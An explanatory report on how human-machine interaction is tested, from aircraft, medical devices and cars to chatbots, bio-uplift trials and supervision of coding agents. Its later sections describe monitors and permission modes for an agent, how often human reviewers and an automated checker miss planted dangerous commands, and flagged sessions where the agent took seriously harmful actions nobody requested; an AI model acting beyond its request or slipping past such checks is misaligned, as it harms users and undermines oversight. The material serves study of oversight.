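The NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider every safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure, and that they take into account all the alerts that could accompany it. It wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to build those methods into its rules. The NTSB also asked for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when many alerts come at once.

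A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the available methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but manufacturers did not have to use them.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It calls for manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act without a command from the crew, and for safety assessments of significant design changes to consider realistic pilot response times. Assuming an instant response is therefore no longer justified. But someone still has to measure realistic response times, and a simulator test that leaves out the alarms will again produce times that are too short.

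### Medical devices

The rules for medical devices describe in more detail how to test with users. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a validation test of the finished design that covers all *critical tasks*, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Users who differ in ways that affect how they use the device count as separate groups, and at least 15 people from each group should take part. A pump for both nurses and patients at home would therefore need at least 30 participants.

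Much of the advice is about keeping the test realistic. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases. Participants should get the same training as real users, followed by a break of an hour or sometimes several days, because people forget. They should not think aloud, as the Gothenburg drivers did, because people do not normally do this when using a device. If real users must cope with several alarms or with distractions, the test should include them, a requirement Boeing's simulator test would not have met.

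The observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. They question participants about what they cannot observe, such as whether participants know that a device is unsafe in oxygen-rich air. Afterwards they interview every participant, because people may make several errors without noticing, or perform perfectly despite being confused by a display.

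In a hypothetical example from the FDA's guidance, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no error had the same difficulty. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. It could not simply promise better training or a clearer manual, because the FDA wants evidence that such measures work.

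In another example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but they don't use a wipe at home. A clearer device would probably not change their habit, so the remaining risk may be acceptable if the benefits outweigh it.

The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other methods. Outside the US, many regulators accept the international standard IEC 62366-1, according to Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy. FDA issued its current guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists three changes in it, which include definitions closer to those of the international standard but no new minimum number of participants.

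A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced guidance in May on what a manufacturer has to send to the FDA. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the final version adds a decision point on whether manufacturers should submit validation test data at all. This depends partly on how complex the device is and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

### Control rooms and cars

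The NRC's guidance for reviewing nuclear control rooms, NUREG-0711, calls for *integrated system validation*, in which crews operate the complete design in a realistic simulator. The crews should resemble those who will run the plant and should not have helped to design the control room. The scenarios cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, and some impose a high workload. If a crew fails one of the pass/fail measures, the designers have to find out why and deal with the problem. The guidance also recommends leaving a margin when interpreting the results, because real crews may vary more than the test crews. Each scenario takes a whole crew and a full simulator, so these tests are small too.

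The United Nations regulates Level 2 car systems, which drivers have to supervise, separately from Level 3 systems, which they don't. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 and requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over, for example by monitoring head and eye movements. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency manoeuvre such as stopping in its lane.

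Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if not. Manufacturers must also track how the system performs in traffic and report safety-critical events to the authorities.

Both regulations govern how the car interacts with its driver, but neither sets a minimum number of ordinary drivers for a test, whereas the FDA's guidance sets a minimum for patients and nurses. An assessor can confirm that a takeover request appears on time without learning whether a new owner would understand it. TNO's driver in the BMW, for example, received his request as intended but misunderstood it.

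### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

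These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

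One reason for the delay was to give companies access to the supporting standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards are supposed to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. This is a substantial task for Article 14, which describes what people should be able to do but not how to test it or what result is good enough.

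The provider of a system that ranks job applicants could easily show that recruiters have a button to reject the ranking. To show that the oversight is effective, the provider would have to give recruiters a mix of correct and wrong rankings and test whether they can tell them apart, as in the airport example with screeners A, B and C. A standard that required only the button would let the provider skip that experiment.

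### What 15 users can prove

Suppose that 15 nurses test a new infusion pump and none of them makes a certain dangerous error. If each nurse has the same probability *p* of making it, and they act independently, the probability that all 15 avoid it is (1 − *p*)^15. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

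(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Even if no nurse makes the error in the test, nearly one in five might make it in practice. To lower this upper limit to 1 per cent, the manufacturer would need to test 299 nurses and see no errors. For large tests with no errors, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of users.

A small test is much better at discovering common errors than at ruling out rare ones:

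| Users tested | Highest error rate compatible with no errors | Chance of seeing an error that 20% of users make | Chance of seeing an error that 1% of users make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 5% |
| 15 | 18% | 96% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The FDA accepts 15 participants because the test is meant to find the part of the design that leads people to make errors, not to estimate how often errors happen. A single participant who flushes a connected line can reveal a confusing screen, and the manufacturer should fix it whether it would confuse 2 per cent of nurses or 20 per cent. The agency also considers the probability of user errors very hard to determine, so it gives more weight to how severe the harm could be.

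A larger test would not necessarily solve this. Testing 300 nurses in a quiet simulated ward might give a precise error rate for those conditions, but the rate on a night shift could be quite different. Similarly, Boeing would not have learned much more by testing 300 pilots in a simulation without the alarms.

The number 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used a piece of software. She took samples of different sizes from them and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90. Samples of five found 86 per cent on average, but one found only 55.

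These figures somewhat overstate how many problems a test finds. The known problems were those found with 60 people, so a problem that affects one person in a thousand would probably not be among them. The study also covered only one piece of software, and its figures count every missed problem equally, whether it is a nuisance or could kill someone. The FDA warns that no formula gives the right number of participants for a particular device, because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem.

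Small samples also make it hard to show that a repair worked. Suppose that, in the infusion example, three of 15 people made the error with the old screen and none of 15 other people made it with the new one. Even if the redesign had made no difference, there would be an 11 per cent chance that all three errors would fall in the first group. The interviews provide better evidence, because five people blamed the old screen and nobody reported trouble with the new one.

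### Two crashes in hands-free cars

Evidence from ordinary use can reveal problems that the tests missed. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks where they are looking.

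In San Antonio, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 miles per hour, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and killed the drivers of both. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked in either crash.

The San Antonio driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning, so the monitoring system treated him as attentive. In the last half minute, he had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, a car must detect repeated glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only after the driver has looked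 ahead for two seconds.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a picture from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position with a phone, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. Researchers who used this signal to measure attention would have counted a driver reading messages as watching the road.

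The car's automatic braking had done well in tests by the US government, Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American insurers. But none of their tests with a stopped car went above about 50 miles per hour, and Ford did not expect the technology to recognise a stationary car at night at motorway speed. BlueCruise had also rated well against its competitors.

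The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance. The evidence for distraction is strong, but it is harder to know what part the automation played, because people also use screens and phones while driving ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was speeding, so she might have crashed even without BlueCruise. Shepardson reported that Ford pointed out the alcohol in its response and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. An investigation can show in detail how a monitoring system failed on one night, but not how many drivers it fails or how many crashes the car prevented.

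### Crash counts without miles

The calculation for 15 nurses also shows why these questions need data from very large numbers of cars. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Drivers using a system would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that it is no worse than this. No approval test can cover that distance, so the data has to come from ordinary driving, and an analyst needs to know how many crashes happened and how many miles people drove with the system on.

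The crash count is incomplete. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

The main reason may be that Tesla finds out about more of its crashes. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of the crashes it reported from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's cars also sent data, but these did not show whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. A manufacturer that learns of fewer of its customers' crashes could therefore appear safer.

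Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate, which also depends on the distance driven. A manufacturer with ten times as many crashes as another could have the safer system if its customers drove twenty times as far with it. The type of road matters too, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use these systems mostly on motorways.

The IIHS avoided part of this problem by comparing the crash rates of Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The cars with Level 2 did not crash less often, and the institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. This is useful evidence against assuming a safety benefit, but some owners may hardly have used the Level 2 system in their cars. The cars were also from model years 2013 to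 2019, so newer systems might do better or worse.

*Naturalistic studies* record people driving normally, usually with cameras in the car, so researchers know how long the system was on. Several such studies, summarised by the NTSB, found that drivers using Level 2 systems handled phones and other devices more and looked away from the road for longer. In one study of a system that required hands on the wheel, the system warned drivers for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption than with older systems from the same manufacturer. Improving a system can therefore make its user less attentive, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect.

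But these studies rarely include enough crashes to calculate a rate, so they measure drivers' behaviour but not its effect on crash risk. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they tend to do so on quiet roads and look away when little is happening, the extra glances may add less risk than expected. They could also add more, since drivers are least prepared for a stopped car when nothing has happened for an hour.

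The missing figure is the number of miles that people drive with automation switched on. In 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report those miles along with the crashes. NHTSA later required the crash reports, but not the miles. In 2026, the NTSB closed the recommendation, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable, and issued new ones calling for automatic crash notification and better data recorders in the cars.

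## How is interaction tested for language models and AI agents?

Someone testing a driving system like BlueCruise knows what it is for, which roads it works on and what the driver has to do. Chatbots have no such fixed task, and neither do *AI agents*, which carry out work such as writing and running code. The same product may help one person write a complaint and another decide whether chest pain needs urgent care. Pilots train on each type of aircraft before they fly it, but most people start using a language model without any instruction.

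The conversation is also open-ended. Each reply depends on what the user has written so far, and the user's next message depends on the reply. Rushby's program could search all seven states of his repaired autopilot, but nobody can list every conversation people might have with a chatbot.

Developers also often replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. Two new models came out during one eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested an OpenAI model under the name "chat-latest", which does not refer to a fixed version, so another team can't be sure of repeating the test on the same model.

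### Designing a test around a conversation

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to design tests for AI products, mainly to detect harm that builds up over repeated use. For example, a student might talk to an AI companion every day for months and come to depend on it emotionally, even though each reply would pass a safety test. Most safety tests are static, meaning they judge replies to individual prompts, whereas an interactive test follows the whole exchange and its effect on the user.

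The evaluator first chooses a scenario, based on what the user wants and who could get hurt. Some users intend harm, such as those planning a biological attack. Others harm themselves or someone else by accident, for instance by trusting a biased model's judgement of a job applicant. The scenario must also specify how the person uses the model. Someone who hands over a whole task and reads only the result has fewer chances to notice a mistake than someone who writes a report with the model paragraph by paragraph.

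The evaluator then sets out a causal path from the model's behaviour to its effect on people. One of the paper's examples is a user who relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and delays getting professional help. The model's reassuring replies might make the user feel that these conversations are enough and so postpone an appointment. Counting reassuring replies would measure the model's behaviour, but not whether it harms anyone. To test the whole path, the evaluator could give two groups versions of the model that differ in warmth, then record how the users feel and whether they make the appointment.

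The evaluator also has to decide whose conversations to study:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live participants | Researchers can compare versions of a model and measure what people think and do | The study is expensive and artificial, and it may expose people to the harm it investigates |
| Logs of real chats | They show how people really use the model, and are numerous enough to include rare events | They are often confidential, and they rarely show what caused what |
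| Simulated users, played by a language model | They are easy to control and can cover situations too risky for real people | They may not behave like real users, and they can misrepresent marginalised groups |

Researchers can combine these sources. One team analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and also surveyed the users over time about their emotional well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that, once experiments with people have shown that a pattern in a model's replies causes harm, developers can keep up with new models by checking them for that pattern without recruiting anyone. This would save a lot of time, but it assumes that the pattern will affect future users in the same way. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. The best-known evidence that testing a model alone can miss a serious problem comes from medicine.

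### A trial of chatbots for medical advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues compared language models' medical knowledge with how much the models help people who use them. They used ten medical scenarios written by doctors and asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

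The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
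| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People in the control group named a relevant condition in about 47 per cent of cases, more often than people who used a model. People who used a model were also no better than the control group at choosing a course of action.

Part of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. Models tested alone received the doctors' full description, but participants often left out important details. One person with the symptoms of gallstones mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where it hurt, and the model suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

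The rest of the loss occurred after the models gave their advice. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 per cent of its conversations, but its users named one in less than 35 per cent of their answers. The models often suggested several conditions, and people without medical training had to choose among them.

The researchers also had language models play the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in about 61 per cent of cases, so a developer who relied on them would have missed much of the problem. A language model probably describes symptoms more completely than most people and more easily identifies the right answer among several.

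This is strong evidence that a model's score on medical questions does not show how well the public will do with its help. It is weaker evidence about people who are actually ill. A patient in pain might mention details that someone reading a scenario leaves out, and would have more reason to read the reply carefully. The three models also date from 2024.

### What tests of newer models add

Researchers have since tested newer models on similar tasks, but apparently nobody has repeated the Oxford experiment with live participants and current models. Hua and colleagues instead wrote four cases in which a patient's first message is vague, and used them in July 2026 to test models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One patient suspects food poisoning and mentions only later that they take insulin and have skipped an injection, which suggests a dangerous complication of diabetes.

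None of the three models began by asking this patient about chronic illness or regular medication. Each model answered all four cases, and nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the case that opened with chest pain, all three models instead started with warning signs and questions. The models were most likely to give advice too early when the patient made the problem sound harmless.

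The team then added a short instruction for the models to ask questions first, correct unsafe plans and finish with a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave premature advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, up from none. But the team mostly scored behaviours that the instruction asked for, so these results mainly show that the models can follow it. The models still did not reliably ask about the decisive facts.

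Hua and colleagues also tried to make simulated patients more realistic. A patient who follows a fixed script reveals the important facts whether or not the model being tested asks for them. For two cases, the team therefore had a language model play the patient and answer only the questions it was asked, in replies as short as text messages. This removes one unfair advantage of simulated patients, but the team did not check whether real patients would answer similarly.

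The format of a test can also affect the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined the test and found that making a model choose an answer from A to D could cause such failures. More natural interaction improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models recognised the diabetic emergency every time. The paper warns against concluding that natural conversation solves the problem. Scripted tests may overstate or understate how dangerous a model would be with real patients, so developers need at least some tests with people to calibrate scripted tests.

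### When success is the feared outcome

In the Oxford trial, the danger was that people got too little help from the models. The same difficulty protects everyone else when someone is trying to make a biological weapon. Uplift studies can measure how much protection this difficulty gives by comparing what people can do with and without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier laboratory studies had only eight or ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The 153 participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on making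 a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the trial used a virus not known to cause disease.

Half the participants could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

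| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. But the AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI therefore seems to have helped people get further, though they rarely finished.

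The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have been able to recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

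The trial can't rule out a moderate uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models dated from mid-2025 and the participants were beginners with limited training in using them.

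AI helped much more in a study of tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were right slightly more than 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of being right, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high.

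As in the Oxford trial, the models alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 0.49 and novices using models scored 0.25. The main exception was a set of very difficult exam questions, on which novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. However, a few participants had found some of these questions posted online, so this is weak evidence that people added something to what the models could do.

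Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests the safeguards stopped few people, though some novices may have met refusals without mentioning them. Neither study shows what a determined expert could do with current models.

### A common measure of harmful uplift

Such studies are hard to compare because researchers choose different tasks and measures. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard method. Researchers would test people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, then calculate a *harmful capability uplift ratio*:

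*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A *U* of 1 means that AI makes no difference. For the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, *U* is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.79. The ratio makes results from different tasks easier to compare, but it does not show the starting rate. An increase from 1 to 5 per cent gives the same *U* as an increase from 15 to 75 per cent, although the second would give far more people the ability to cause harm.

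If people can't do the task at all without AI, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new capability. In a small study, an infinite *U* could also be due to chance, because even if none of ten people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

In uplift studies, missing a real danger could be worse than raising a false alarm, which most researchers take particular care to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a *U* of 5. If a study finds no significant difference, the researchers should also test whether the uplift is small enough to be acceptable.

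In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *U* on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is reassuring if only a fivefold uplift would be dangerous, but not if a twofold uplift would be. Statistics can't determine which limit is right, because that depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage they could do.

Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on characteristics such as complexity and required expertise, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their worked example uses invented numbers, and the validation has not yet been done.

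They also want to forecast uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and to run new human trials mainly when the forecast exceeds a set limit. This would require many past trials, but their review lists only nine evaluations, four of which do not give the number of participants. The forecasts could also be misleading if high benchmark scores do not lead to better performance by people, as seems to have happened in the laboratory trial.

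*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether uplift studies should aim for a yes-or-no answer. It recommends studying how AI changes people's behaviour, such as how novices react to errors, because this could suggest new safeguards. The step-by-step records in Hong and colleagues' trial support this view, since they showed progress that the completion rates did not. But developers still have to judge how much uplift is too much when they decide whether to release a model.

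Shared rules would make either kind of study more useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on the standards that medical researchers use to plan and report trials.

### People who supervise agents

An AI agent can act for hours, so its user can't check everything it does. Much of the public data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

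Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100. The analysis excluded sessions that ran without a user's involvement, which make up a substantial share of the agent's use.

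Expert users gave the agent more to do at a time, about 12 actions per message compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. However, a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have been rated as experts partly because their sessions went well.

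Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users also let the agent run without individual approvals more often as they gain experience, from about 20 per cent of sessions among new users to more than 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions.

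Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible strategy if they notice problems in time, but the figures don't measure how many they miss.

To measure how well users catch dangerous actions, researchers need to know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. The users might be careless, or nearly all of the requests might be harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about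 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. This resembles the loss of attention in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited.

Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a program checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published figures also reveal how often both missed the same danger:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
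|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Having such testers also check every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

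This is good evidence that people can become very poor at reviewing a long series of requests, but how poor they are at work is less certain. The testers were not using their own code, so they had little to lose from a mistake, and Anthropic published the results to justify changing its product. The announcement also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers can't calculate how well the testers distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

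Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People seem to review some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting a task, compared with 3 per cent of its individual actions. A plan gives users more to disagree with, so the difference does not prove that they review plans more carefully. But it suggests that reviewing a few important decisions might be a better use of their attention than reviewing hundreds of small ones.

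Supervisors could also use AI to help them judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports an experiment in which 416 people judged safety-related questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe. Without help, groups of three correctly judged 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2 per cent when a model suggested up to three answers, and to 84.9 per cent when a model split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. With help, accuracy on safe plans rose.

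Across all the tasks, groups without help were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that one of the models got wrong. With that model's suggestions, they were right on 20.6 per cent. The researchers caution that their comparison does not prove the help caused this difference. If the help did cause it, a team that looked only at overall accuracy could adopt a tool that makes its supervisors worse at catching the model's mistakes.

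### Do users know what an agent is allowed to do?

A user can supervise an agent properly only if they know when it will ask for permission. Claude Code has several permission modes. In one, it asks the user before acting. In auto mode, the checking program decides, and "bypass permissions" mode turns the requests off. A user who has left the agent in bypass mode but thinks it will ask before deleting a folder is in much the same position as Degani when he forgot about his cruise control.

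Claude Code has some of the features that Leveson's group found confusing in aircraft. Its mode can change indirectly, because if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Switching modes can also have a side effect. Auto mode ignores some of the broad permissions that users have set up, but these apply again as soon as the user leaves it.

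In August 2026, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, unless users had chosen another setting. Anthropic notified users, but some may not have read the notice or may have forgotten it. Users can also forget their own choices. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands on their computer.

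Nobody appears to have measured how often users are wrong about which permission mode an agent is in or what that mode allows. Anthropic's figures show which settings people choose and what they approve, but not what they believe. Someone who approves a dangerous command may not be paying attention, or may wrongly think the checking program will still stop it. Only the second would be mode confusion, but the logs look the same in both cases.

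The methods developed for pilots would work here with few changes. Researchers could interrupt a session at a random moment and ask the user what would happen if the agent tried to delete a folder or send a file to another company. The software tracks which mode is active, so they could check the answer immediately. They would have to limit how often they asked each user, because the question reminds people to check the mode.

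## Why does AI safety work seldom treat this as a method of its own?

Critics often complain that AI safety researchers test models and leave out the people who use them. The lack of research on whether users know an agent's permission mode fits this complaint. The best-known evidence for the complaint is a count from 2023.

### Counting the evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They sorted these evaluations into their three layers. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, give the shares:

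| Layer | Example of a question at this layer | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model make factual errors? | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Do people rely on the model too much? | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Does widespread use change the labour market? | 5.3% |

The count included only evaluations with published results on a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a set of test inputs with a way to score the outputs, or a method such as an experiment with users. A list of test questions therefore counted as much as a study with hundreds of participants. Lists are cheaper to produce, so they would outnumber such studies even if researchers spent the same amount on both.

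The rule also excluded methods that nobody had yet tried on generative AI, including most of those used in human factors. Some cases fit either of two layers. *Red teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, normally tests capability, but it can also show how much effort an attacker needs, which belongs under human interaction. The human interaction layer also includes harm to workers who label disturbing outputs, so the 9.1 per cent does not measure research on joint systems. Still, the gap is so large that sorting the cases differently would be unlikely to reverse it.

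Nobody appears to have repeated this count. The closest newer survey is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 developer reports published at model release and 248 later sources. They found developers' reporting sparse and often superficial, but they looked at matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used.

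The complaint continued in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), which observed that most evaluations test the model without real users. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) still finds that many neglect the human side. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) reports that even tests of whole interactions often rely on automated scoring where human judgement is needed. These papers all argue for change, and their general remarks are weaker evidence than a count of evaluations would be.

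Kulveit and colleagues ask developers to report how well people work with each new model, alongside the model's scores when working alone. Their request suggests that system cards, the documents published with new models, don't routinely include this. They credit Anthropic's Economic Index with some relevant figures, such as the share of tasks in which the model assists people rather than replacing them (52 per cent in 2026). But that figure describes how people use the model and doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes.

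The complaint therefore seems fair for general-purpose models before their release, but it is not fair for breast screening or aviation, where researchers have tested people and machines together for decades. Some large studies of language models are also exceptions, including the Oxford trial of medical advice and Anthropic's test with planted commands.

### Models have no fixed use

One reason to test a language model alone is that its developer does not know what people will do with it. The maker of an infusion pump can list the critical tasks and recruit nurses to perform them. A trial of a language model with patients reveals little about how programmers will fare with it, while a test of how often it states falsehoods is relevant to both groups. Reuel and colleagues left out particular applications for a similar reason, since these require knowledge that the model's developer often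 lacks.

This is a good explanation for tests of a new model, but a weaker one for tests of a finished product. Anthropic knows what Claude Code is for and has data on hundreds of thousands of sessions. It could pick the most dangerous of the common tasks in those sessions and test users on them, as the FDA asks device makers to do.

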